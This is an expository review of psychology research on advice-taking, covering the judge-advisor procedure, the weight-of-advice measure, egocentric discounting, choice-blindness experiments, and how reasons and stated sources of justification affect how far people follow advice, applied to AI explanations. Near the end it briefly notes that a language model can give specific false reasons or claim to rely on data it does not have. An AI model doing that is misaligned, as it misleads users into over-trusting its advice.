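# Reasons, confidence and expertise in advice: what studies of human advisors predict about AI explanations

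## How advice-taking is studied and measured

Advice-taking means revising one's judgment in light of someone else's. For example, a patient might hear a second opinion before agreeing to surgery, or a manager might read a consultant's forecast before setting a budget. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move towards advice in such situations and what makes them move further. They have studied the influence of an advisor's reasons, expressed confidence and apparent expertise, among other factors.

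Most of the advisors in these experiments were people, or participants believed they were. Computer programs now give advice too, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, routinely give reasons for their advice. Researchers can use the older experiments to predict how people will respond to those reasons, and most of the measures they use to test these predictions come from the same experiments.

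### The judge-advisor procedure

Much of this research uses the judge-advisor system, a set-up that Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge makes the final decision and receives an estimate or recommendation from the advisor, which can be a person or a system. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* why the field needed a new set-up. Research on group decisions had mostly studied equal partners who reach a joint answer, and research on individual decisions had left other people out. Neither approach fits someone who listens to advice but decides alone and is responsible for the result.

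In a typical experiment, the judge first answers a question unaided. The experimenter then shows the judge the advisor's answer, which the advisor gave without knowing the judge's. The judge answers the question again and can keep the first answer, adopt the advisor's or choose one in between. Many experimenters pay a bonus for accurate final answers to give judges a reason to use the advice well.

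Researchers record the judge's first answer so that they don't mistake prior agreement for influence. A judge whose final answer is close to the advice may have moved toward it, or may have held that view from the start. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments on how people use the predictions of statistical models, makes this argument for recording people's own predictions before they see the model's.

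Asking people for a first answer, as the standard procedure does, probably understates how much advice influences those who seek it before thinking, as many chatbot users do. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, describe several laboratory studies in which people who had not made their own estimate ended up closer to their advisors than people who had.

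### The weight of advice

For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first answer, and a weight of 1 means the judge fully adopted the advice. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the arithmetic with a question about the year the Suez Canal opened. The judge first answers 1905, and the advisor answers 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early.

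The two answers are 75 years apart. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.27 moves 20 years and answers 1885, an error of 16 years. A judge who gives it a weight of 0.5 answers 1867.5, an error of a year and a half. The midpoint is so close because one answer was too early and the other too late by similar amounts. When both answers err in the same direction, the midpoint's error is the average of the two errors. Over many questions, then, the average error from taking the midpoint cannot be larger than that from picking one of the two answers at random, and it is smaller if the answers sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth.

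How much weight should advice get? Suppose that the two answers are independent and that neither person tends to err in one direction. Let J be the judge's error variance, meaning the average squared distance of the judge's answers from the truth, and let A be the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final answer is

(1 − w)²J + w²A

and this is smallest when

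w = J / (J + A).

The best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and advisor's error variances. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same rule by finding the true value that would make the two answers most likely. If judge and advisor are equally good, the weight is 0.5 and the final answer has half the error variance of either answer alone. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the weight is 0.75. The final answer's variance is also 0.75, which is lower than the advisor's. So even a much weaker judge should not just copy the advisor, because her answer still contains some information that the advisor lacks.

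Judges seldom know how they compare with their advisors. Bednarik and Schultze work through what happens when a judge overrates herself. If a judge is exactly as good as her advisor but believes that her error variance is only a third of his, she gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Her final error variance is then 62.5% of its initial value, whereas plain averaging would have reduced it to 50%. Averaging is safer when the two differ little in ability or when the judge has no good way of telling who is better.

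### Egocentric discounting

Real judges give advice less weight than that. In Yaniv's Study 1, 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events from the last 300 years. In the second round, a computer showed them their own earlier estimate for each question and another drawn at random from a pool of 50 given by other students. A letter such as A or K identified each advisor, and the advisor changed from question to question. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the study. They earned one shekel for every final estimate more accurate than average.

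The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. This pattern is called egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own estimate more weight than an equally good estimate from someone else. Under the formula above, a weight of 0.27 would be right for a judge whose error variance was little more than a third of the advisor's. But these judges' first answers were off by 56 years on average, while the advisors' were off by 50.

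Yaniv split the students by the accuracy of their first answers. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. Under the formula, less accurate students should give advice more weight, but both groups gave it much less than would have served them best.

Giving the advice too little weight only slightly reduced the students' accuracy, because most of the gain came from giving it some weight at all. Taking the advice into account cut their mean error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, about a fifth. Yaniv then used the true dates to work out the best weight for each trial, which averaged 0.44. Raising every weight by the missing 0.17 would have cut the students' errors by only a further 3 to 6%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

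Many later experiments have repeated the finding. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found that people answering estimation questions typically move about a third of the way toward the advice. The evidence for discounting is weaker when people choose between options, and in several such experiments participants readily took advice.

An average weight of 0.3 can come from people who rarely move 30% of the way towards the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1: people ignored the advice on some questions, split the difference on some and adopted the advice on others. Of Yaniv's 450 individual answers, 58% had a weight of 0.3 or less and 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more. But when Love and colleagues had 89 people judge the mix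 of colours in a display with the help of a machine's recommendation, the most common pattern was a steady compromise between the two estimates. This matters for any experiment on reasons or confidence. If adding a reason raises the mean weight from 0.3 to 0.4, the increase could come from everybody moving slightly further or from one judge in ten switching from ignoring the advice to adopting it.

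### More reliance and selective reliance

The mean weight also does not show whether judges changed their answers when they should have. Yaniv's Study 3 offers some initial evidence. The computer generated advice for 76 participants by adding a set number of years to their first answers or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Participants gave the helpful advice somewhat more weight. Among the more knowledgeable half, advice at a medium distance received a weight of 0.33 when it pointed the right way and 0.23 when it pointed the wrong way. They could tell the two apart to some degree, presumably because the helpful dates fitted other things they remembered. But the mean error hardly changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.4 years.

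When a judge must choose between options, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign, they cannot move partway towards the advice, so researchers count answers instead. The simplest measure is the share of final answers that match the advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which traces how AI researchers adopted the judge-advisor framework, objects that this measure doesn't separate people who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. Other researchers therefore count how often people switch from their first answer to the advised one.

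Switching is only sometimes the right choice, so researchers need to count switches separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when a judge's first answer conflicts with an AI system's advice. If the advice is right, the judge either corrects the first answer or wrongly keeps it. If the advice is wrong, the judge either rightly keeps the first answer or gives up a correct answer to follow the advice. Following wrong advice is called overreliance.

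All this can be summarised by how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Selective reliance means following right advice more often than wrong advice, and it is measured by the gap between the two rates. Someone who follows 90% of both right and wrong advice relies on it heavily but not selectively. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that such a person can look successful. If the system is usually right, she will perform well by accepting its advice without judging it.

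In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When a system's advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. The gap of 14 percentage points means that people were only weakly selective.

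Berger and colleagues conclude that people followed too little advice overall and were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong. Their averages give a rough estimate of how many right answers people lost by following too little advice. Out of every 100 cases, the AI system disagreed with the person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. A person who always followed the system's advice would have got 21 right.

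An explanation can change how often judges take advice without helping them tell whether the advice is right. In an invented example, judge and advisor disagree on questions with two possible answers, so one of them must be right. Without an explanation, judges switch to the advice in 60% of cases when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. With an explanation, they switch in 75% and 55%. Both rates rise by 15 points, so the gap between them is still 20 points.

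| Disagreements in which the advisor is right (out of 100) | Right final answers without an explanation | Right final answers with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 69 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |

*Invented figures.*

In the top row, judges without an explanation accept 48 of the 80 right recommendations and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 60 right answers. With an explanation, they accept 60 of the right recommendations and reject 9 of the wrong ones, so they gain 12 right answers and lose 3. In the bottom row, wrong advice is more common than right advice, so the same shift does harm. An experimenter who ran only the top row would correctly report that the explanation improved decisions by nine percentage points, but it did so only because the advisor was usually right. An explanation that helped judges tell right advice from wrong would widen the gap between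 the acceptance rates for the two. For example, if it raised acceptance of right advice from 60% to 75% while acceptance of wrong advice stayed at 40%, accuracy would rise in every row.

The bottom row is plausible. The relevant figure is the advisor's accuracy when it disagrees with the person it advises, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In Berger and colleagues' data, it was about 62%, against 77% overall. An expert who gets most of the easy cases right unaided will disagree with a good system mainly on cases where the system is less reliable.

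In experiments, explanations have changed how people respond to an AI system's right and wrong advice while leaving overall accuracy about the same. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested whether it helps to show people the outcomes that an AI system predicts. Participants who saw the predictions overrode fewer of the system's wrong recommendations but made better use of its right ones, so accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three versions of the task. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which separates the probability of following an AI system from the ability to tell its good advice from its bad, discusses an experiment with the same pattern. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right, worsened them when it was wrong and produced no observable gain overall. These effects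 are visible only when results for right and wrong advice are reported separately, as they are in some newer experiments on written AI explanations, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

### What the usual measures leave out

The weight of advice works well as long as the final answer falls between the first answer and the advice. In Yaniv's Study 1, the final answer fell in that range more than 95% of the time. But if the judge in the Suez example found the advice absurd and moved from 1905 to 1915, the weight would be −0.13. The weight can also be misleading when the advice is close to the first answer. If the advice had been 1904 and the judge had moved to 1900 for some unrelated reason, the weight would be 5.

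Researchers commonly cap weights that fall below 0 or above 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, drops every round in which the advice and the first answer were less than five units apart, then sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but setting negative weights to 0 makes a judge who moves away from the advice indistinguishable from one who ignores it. If an overbearing explanation moved half of the judges to a weight of 0.4 and the other half to −0.2, the true mean would be 0.1 but the reported mean would be 0.2.

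People sometimes move away from advice. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw an advisor's estimate and were then explicitly asked to form an independent opinion. They adjusted away from the estimate, and their answers ended up further from it than those of people who had made up their minds before seeing it. It is hard to know how often reasons have this effect from studies that cut off the negative values.

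A larger gap is that the advice in most of these studies is a bare number, whereas advisors outside the laboratory usually give reasons. According to Kämmer and colleagues, laboratory researchers have studied numerical estimates more than any other kind of advice, and Treffenstädt remarks that the advisor is often reduced to "a series of computer-generated numbers". Numbers are practical because they are easy to vary and score, and Yaniv set verbal advice aside because judges cannot weight it in the same way.

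Using a language model resembles laboratory advice tasks even less. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model's answer may be partly right, may argue for two options at once, and may come during a long exchange with no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects it. A user may also accept the argument but reject the recommendation, which neither of the standard measures records.

The missing reasons may account for part of what the experiments found. Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to judges knowing the reasons for their own answers but not the reasons for the advisor's.

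## Do people discount advice because they cannot see its reasons?

Yaniv suggests that people weight an opinion by how much evidence they can bring to mind for it. If so, a judge will tend to favor her own answer even when the advisor knows as much as she does. For example, a judge who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 might remember that Britain occupied Egypt in the late nineteenth century, but she doesn't know why the advisor answered 1830 or whether he was guessing.

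If Yaniv is right, an advisor who states his reasons should usually have more influence than one who gives only a number. A chatbot that explains its answers should then face less egocentric discounting than the anonymous students whose dates Yaniv showed his participants. But bad reasons should reduce an advisor's influence, as when a judge learns that her advisor confused Suez with another canal. Stated reasons should therefore make an advisor's influence depend more on how good the advice is. They should raise the average weight judges give to advice only if the reasons are better than judges had assumed.

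### Evidence that fits the account

Yaniv's evidence for this is indirect, because he did not show participants an advisor's reasons. People who know more can presumably recall more in support of their answers, so they should give advice less weight. The more accurate students in his Study 1 gave it less weight, and the difference was larger in Study 2, where 48 people answered 24 date questions and saw advice that a computer picked from a pool of 120 real estimates. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near their own answer, 0.27 at a medium distance and 0.17 when it was far away. The less accurate half gave it 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, so they hardly discounted it.

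*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) cites other researchers who similarly found that judges rely more on advice when they say they know little about a question and when the task is hard. In both situations, judges probably have less support for their first answer.

A simpler explanation is that people may have a rough idea of how good they are at historical dates. That alone would lead the weaker ones to rely more on advice, whether or not they can recall any reasons. Yaniv considered two rival explanations. One was that people overestimate their abilities. He objected that this doesn't explain why the weaker students gave advice more weight, or why judges in an earlier experiment gave good advice more weight than poor advice. The other was that people feel committed to an answer once they have given it. But his participants typed their answers in private, earned money for accuracy and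 never had to justify themselves, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared people who had formed their own opinion with "blindfolded" participants, who had only other people's opinions to go on. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants weighted those opinions without bias and gave more accurate estimates, though they were less confident in them. Yaniv's account predicts this result, since someone without an opinion has no private reasons for it. But any account on which people favour their own answers predicts the same result, because the blindfolded participants had no answer to favour. A better test would separate a person's reasons from the answer she believes to be hers.

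### Switching the labels

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They used a technique called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly alter a person's earlier answer and then present it to her as her own. Most people don't notice the change.

In the first of four experiments, 99 Americans recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries on a slider from 0 to 100. In a second round, they saw two numbers for each country, one labeled as their earlier answer and the other as another participant's, and could revise their estimate. For seven of the countries, the first number was their earlier answer and the second was the correct figure, though they didn't know it was correct. For the eighth, the researchers presented the participant's earlier answer as the other person's and a made-up number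 as the participant's own. Someone who had answered 72, for example, read that she had answered 67 and that another participant had answered 72.

Trouche and colleagues distinguish a rational and a biased form of the missing-reasons account. In the rational form, judges draw on the considerations that actually led them to their answer. Those considerations support 72, so a judge who thinks about the country again should find 72 more convincing, whoever she believes gave it, and the weight of the supposed advice should be above 0.5. In the biased form, judges look for reasons to support whichever answer they take to be theirs, so the judge would find reasons for 67.

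At the end, the researchers described the switch and asked participants whether they had noticed it. In this experiment 23% said yes, although about two thirds of these could not name the country. The researchers excluded everyone who said yes. The remaining participants gave the supposed advice an average weight of 0.39, so they favoured a number the researchers had made up over their own estimate from a few minutes earlier.

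They did give it more weight than the advice on the ordinary questions, which they weighted at 0.23. Their original reasons may have influenced them after all. But familiarity could also explain the difference, since people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. The participant in the example had already seen 72 but not 67.

In Experiment 2, the researchers therefore used two of the participant's real answers. On question 4, they presented her answer to that question as the advice and her answer to question 7 as her own answer, and on question 7 they did the reverse. In Experiment 3, they also subtracted a year from both numbers so that neither would look familiar. In Experiment 4, they swapped answers again and asked people to respond as quickly as possible.

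| Experiment | Participants | Said they noticed | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of supposed advice, switched questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Made-up number labelled as own | 99 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. Two real answers swapped | 100 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. Swapped and lowered by a year | 50 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. Swapped, with quick responses | 50 | 26% | 0.16 | 0.22 |

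*Mean weights from Trouche and colleagues, for participants who did not report noticing the switch.*

All the weights in the last column are significantly below 0.5. People favoured the number labelled as their own even though their original reasons, if they had any, supported the other number. If they had no reasons and were just guessing, they were no better informed about the basis for their own answers than about the basis for the advisor's. In that case, a lack of access to the advisor's reasons cannot explain why participants moved only about a fifth of the way towards correct figures on the ordinary questions. The rational form of the account therefore cannot fully explain discounting.

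Not seeing the reasons for advice could still be part of why people discount it. A person with a good reason for her answer is presumably the most likely to notice that it has changed, and the researchers excluded everyone who reported noticing. Their results may therefore come mostly from people with weak reasons for their answers. Trouche and colleagues reply that three quarters of the participants in Experiment 1 noticed nothing, so these people were hardly unusual. But reasons may still have mattered less to them than usual.

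An earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe, also suggests that labels don't fully determine how much weight judges give a forecast. Judges combined four forecasts, and one was sometimes their own earlier forecast under someone else's name. They gave it as much weight as when it carried their own name. So a judge's earlier answer can keep its advantage under a false label, at least when she doesn't believe that one of the other numbers is hers.

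Experiment 4 tested the biased form. If people need time to invent reasons for the answer labelled as theirs, hurrying them should reduce discounting. Hurrying had no such effect. The weight of the supposed advice was 0.22, against 0.26 in Experiment 2, and the difference was not significant. People who took longer to answer did not discount more either. This evidence is fairly weak, however, because the hurried participants took 5.4 seconds per question instead of 6.3, and a second or two may be enough to think of some reason why life expectancy in a given country is high or low. The average of 0.22 also comes from only 31 people.

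Soll and Mannes had already tested this explanation in another way in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011). According to Trouche and colleagues, some of the judges no longer had the cues they had used for their first estimates when they received the advice. If people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons for them, these judges should have discounted advice less, but they did not.

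Soll and Mannes also asked judges to rate their own ability and their advisors'. The judges overrated themselves, but this did not fully explain why they discounted advice. In the same experiment, people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both situations. People will evidently average two estimates without seeing the reasons for either, as long as neither estimate is their own.

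### Wariness as an alternative

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people discount advice because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly, so someone who believes whatever she hears is easy to mislead. She would be safer favouring her own view whenever someone contradicts it, unless she has some sign that the other person is reliable. The researchers call this "vigilant conservatism" and think it evolved. Their account explains what discounting is for, and several psychological mechanisms could produce it. Because the wariness is a default, it would apply even to an anonymous stranger's guess about life expectancy, though the stranger had no motive to lie.

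The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the others fall short. None of the four experiments varied the advisor's interests. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, provides some theoretical support. In its evolutionary models, fixed expectations about how benevolent others are can emerge under conditions that nearly always hold to some degree when people take advice. The models make the explanation plausible but don't show that real judges discount advice for this reason.

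People may also still discount advice because they think too highly of themselves. A participant who thinks she is better than the average stranger will favour whatever number she believes to be hers. Trouche and colleagues argue against this explanation because the more accurate participants in Experiments 2 and 3 did not discount advice more than the others. If people discount advice because they think highly of themselves, and have some idea of how accurate they are, the more accurate ones should have discounted more. But that result also conflicts with Yaniv's finding that people who know more give advice less weight, which was the main evidence for his account. How knowledge affects discounting may depend on the task.

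Explanations should make people discount advice less, whether they discount it because they are wary or because they cannot see its reasons. Trouche and colleagues expect judges to be less wary when they trust the advisor or find his argument strong, and they cite several experiments in which exchanging arguments had this effect. For Yaniv, reasons help because they supply knowledge the judge lacks. If the judge is wary, they help because she can examine the advice herself instead of taking the advisor's word for it, so it should matter a great deal whether she can check them.

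### Arguments that people can check

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) began with three problems whose answers anyone can verify by thinking. In one of them, a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball, which is 5 cents, though the answer that comes to mind is 10.

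After each problem, 42 students in Paris read an argument that an earlier participant had given. One argument for 5 cents was that a bat at $1.05 costs a dollar more than a ball at 5 cents, and the two add up to $1.10. The researchers chose arguments of similar length for the right and wrong answers, and none contained phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess". The students knew nothing about the source except that he or she had taken part in the same experiment the week before.

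On 40 occasions, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and on 18 of them (45%) the student switched to it. On 35 occasions, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched.

The researchers repeated this online with 215 people and a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

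Only 19 people solved the problem and could explain why their answer was right, and none of them changed their minds after reading an argument for the usual wrong answer. Of the 166 people who gave that wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for the right one. Afterwards, 62 of the 65 could explain the solution themselves, so they had not simply deferred. The people who had been surest of their wrong answer were as likely to switch as the rest.

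Three follow-up experiments addressed obvious objections. In one, people read arguments for both answers, and 42% switched. In another, the researchers picked the arguments at random from those that earlier participants had written, and 49% switched. The third asked instead whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct and the old argument for "yes" invalid. Only one of the 26 people with the right answer was persuaded by that argument, so it had originally persuaded people by its logic and not by how it sounded.

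These people followed right advice in 39 to 49% of cases and wrong advice almost never. In the AI experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, the gap between the two rates was only 14 percentage points. The comparison makes arguments look somewhat more effective than they are, because the people who saw an argument for a wrong answer had already worked out the right one and could see the mistake. A doctor who has correctly judged a skin lesion to be benign often has no such proof. Still, Mercier argues in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) that people are generally more objective and demanding about other people's arguments than about their own.

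Trouche, Sander and Mercier did not include a group that saw only another person's answer, so some participants might have switched even without an argument. A later study makes this unlikely to account for much of the effect. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

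### Arguments from unsure or untrusted people

In a conversation, people can hear how sure the other person sounds, and this might influence them more than the argument does. To test this, Trouche, Sander and Mercier had 98 Swiss students solve the problem about Paul and Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups they analysed, at least one member had found the right answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In four of those 11 groups, the most confident member had initially been wrong. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%.

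Those students had no particular reason to distrust each other. In *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*, Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019) varied trust in the source directly, in four experiments with arguments of this checkable kind. Trust sometimes affected how people responded. But response times and people's later performance on similar problems suggested that it did so by changing how many times they considered the argument. Once they considered it, they seem to have judged it the same way whoever it came from. If so, a distrusted advisor can still persuade people with a good argument, but more of them will pass over it.

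### Where checking breaks down

For an argument to help, the person receiving it has to know enough to recognise a correct solution. Trouche, Sander and Mercier discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The solution depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had presumably never learned. Base-rate problems in statistics are another exception. Arguments for the textbook answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it, and experts have disagreed about some of these problems.

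Sometimes a sound argument fails to persuade people who know enough to follow it. In their last experiment, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 151 French children, aged about 11, a problem about a stamp collector. He buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has gained €20, but many people say €10. On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 did, and confidence seemed to matter more.

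The researchers think children could add up the payments correctly without being able to say what was wrong with the tempting answer. The mistake is to count the extra €10 paid to buy the stamp back, compared with the last sale price, as a loss that cancels the first gain. So to change someone's mind, an advisor may need to show where that person went wrong as well as why the advisor's own answer is right.

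Most advice is harder to check than any of this. Suppose the advisor on the Suez question answers 1865 and adds that the canal opened under Napoleon III, who lost his throne in 1870. The judge can see that this, if true, rules out her own answer of 1905, but to know whether it is true she has to remember it, look it up or trust the advisor. A mistaken advisor could give an equally specific false claim, as language models sometimes do, and his reason would look just as good. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, the judge has everything she needs to find the error in an argument for 10 cents.

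So the results on reasoning problems do not establish that reasons make people more selective about estimates and forecasts. Reasons might instead make people more willing to accept such advice. To find out, researchers have to add reasons to the kind of numerical advice that Yaniv studied.

### Adding reasons to numerical advice

An early experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the effect of giving people relevant facts, though not quite reasons. It used the Delphi method, developed at RAND, in which group members make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) compared different kinds of feedback using 20 general-knowledge questions. When they added a relevant fact to the usual summary, more people changed their answers and accuracy rose significantly. Telling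 people where their own answer ranked in the group made no difference to accuracy.

This shows that information beyond a bare number can lead people to revise their estimates in the right direction. But the researchers supplied the facts, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe an advisor who might be wrong. More revisions also don't necessarily mean that people gave the advice more weight, because someone who learns a useful fact may use it to correct her own estimate and pay no more attention to the group's answers than before.

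Hütter and Ache gave judges more evidence for the advice by letting them look up more estimates. Students at the University of Tübingen estimated the calories in various dishes. When they saw a single piece of advice far from their own estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.17. In another experiment, participants could look up as many further estimates as they liked, all of which broadly agreed. When the advice was far from their own estimate, they looked up about nine on average and gave the average of the advice a weight of 0.40.

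That is a large increase, but still much too small. The average of nine independent advisors who are each as good as the judge has a ninth of her error variance, so the formula for the best weight gives it 0.9. Hütter and Ache calculated that their participants fell 0.39 short of weighting every estimate equally, their own included. If people discount advice because they have too little information in its favour, nine agreeing estimates should have closed more of the gap. Hütter and Ache studied extra estimates instead of reasons partly because people often see what others think without seeing why. They add that people who judge by intuition may have no concrete reasons to report, or may make some up afterwards.

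The most direct test of Yaniv's prediction is Georgiev's (2020) master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *Reducing egocentric advice discounting*. Georgiev asked a convenience sample of 118 people to date ten historical events, then showed them an anonymous advisor's estimates. About half, chosen at random, also saw brief explanations of how the advisor had arrived at them. Both groups discounted the advice, and Georgiev found no reliable difference in how much they did so.

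This result does not settle the question, as Georgiev acknowledges, partly because the sample was small. If people's average weights varied as much as in Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 0.1, for example from 0.25 to 0.35. It would probably miss a smaller one. Georgiev also compared only the average discounting in the two groups. If convincing explanations raised the weight of some estimates and unconvincing ones lowered the weight of others, the average could stay the same even though the reasons had affected people's judgments.

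## Advice justified by analysis, by intuition or by weak arguments

Georgiev's averages do not show whether convincing explanations had a different effect from unconvincing ones. Other researchers have kept the recommendation the same and varied the justification. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse.

The presence claim is that judges give advice more weight when it comes with any justification at all. Researchers test this by giving some judges a justification and others only the recommendation. The form claim is that some kinds of justification carry more weight than others, such as an appeal to data rather than to a hunch, even when the advisor otherwise makes the same points. The quality claim is that judges ignore how good a justification is. Testing this requires sound and weak reasons for the same recommendation, and judges who know enough to tell them apart.

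An advisor can nearly always add a justification and choose its form, even when the advice is poor. If judges respond to the presence and form of a justification but not to its quality, bad advisors gain as much from explaining themselves as good ones do.

The best-known evidence for the presence claim is a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher approached 120 people as they began to use a college library's copier and asked to go first with five or twenty pages. The researcher gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a hurry") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small (five pages), but no better than giving no reason when it was larger (twenty pages).

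Letting someone use a copier also differs from taking advice. The person who lets another go first loses a few minutes at most and has no question to get right, whereas a judge who accepts bad advice ends up with a worse answer.

### Gut feeling and market research

Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer (2014), in *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking*, asked whether people follow advice less when the advisor justifies it by intuition instead of analysis. A chapter with the same title in Tzioti's doctoral thesis, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (2010), describes three experiments with business students.

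In Experiment 1, 76 students played a junior product manager whose company was considering launching an American brand of potato chips in Italy. They read a summary of the market and rated the launch on a slider from 0 ("definitely a no-go") to 100 ("definitely a go"). Then a colleague made three points in favour of the launch, including that Italians are keen on American products. In one group the colleague opened each point with a phrase like "My gut tells me", and in another with a phrase like "The market research data tell me". A third group read the same points without an opening phrase. Everyone then rated the launch again.

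To check the phrases beforehand, Tzioti asked people to rate them from 0 (very intuitive) to 10 (very analytic). The three gut phrases scored about 2, and the three data phrases scored between 6.9 and 7.9.

The colleague never gave a number, so Tzioti counted the advice as a recommendation of 100. The students gave it a mean weight of 0.31 when the colleague cited data, 0.16 when he cited nothing and 0.03 when he cited his gut feeling. A student who started at 60 would have moved to about 72, 66 and 61 respectively.

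The difference between the data and gut-feeling groups is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment. The comparisons with the third group are less certain. Tzioti reports a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for each, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.07 for both. So it is fairly clear that citing data worked better than citing gut feeling, but less clear whether data helped, gut feeling hurt, or both.

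The weights of 0.31 and 0.03 average 0.17, almost exactly the weight students gave advice with no opening phrase. A researcher who had pooled the two kinds of justification and compared them with no justification would have concluded that justifying advice makes no difference. Something similar may have happened in Georgiev's experiment.

Tzioti contrasts the gut-feeling result with the copier study, since here a justification seems to have made people less willing to go along. But the experiment does not cleanly test whether the presence of a justification matters. Students in what Tzioti calls the "no justification" condition also read that Italians are keen on American products, which is a reason to launch. All three groups had the colleague's reasons. They differed in where the colleague said those reasons came from, so the experiment tests the form of the justification.

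To gauge how sceptical these students were, we can use the formula for the best weight to calculate how inaccurate an advisor would have to be to deserve a given weight. A weight of 0.31 is right if the colleague's error variance is about 2.2 times the student's own, a weight of 0.16 if it is about 5 times, and a weight of 0.03 if it is about 32 times. It is hard to believe that a colleague in the same job is that much less accurate just because he relies on intuition.

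These ratios depend on treating the advice as 100. If the students took "it should be a go" to mean something more like 80, then a move from 60 to 72 covers more than half the distance, and the true weight is about 0.6. The move from 60 to 61 is still tiny.

The students had some reason to respond to the phrases. The colleague made the same points in every group, but "the market research data tell me" implies that somebody has done market research, and it is sensible to give more weight to a claim backed by research than to the same claim made on a hunch. The students couldn't see the research, so they had to trust that it existed and was sound. That may be reasonable among colleagues who seldom mention data they don't have, but it is less reasonable with a language model, which can easily open any answer with such a phrase, even when it has no data.

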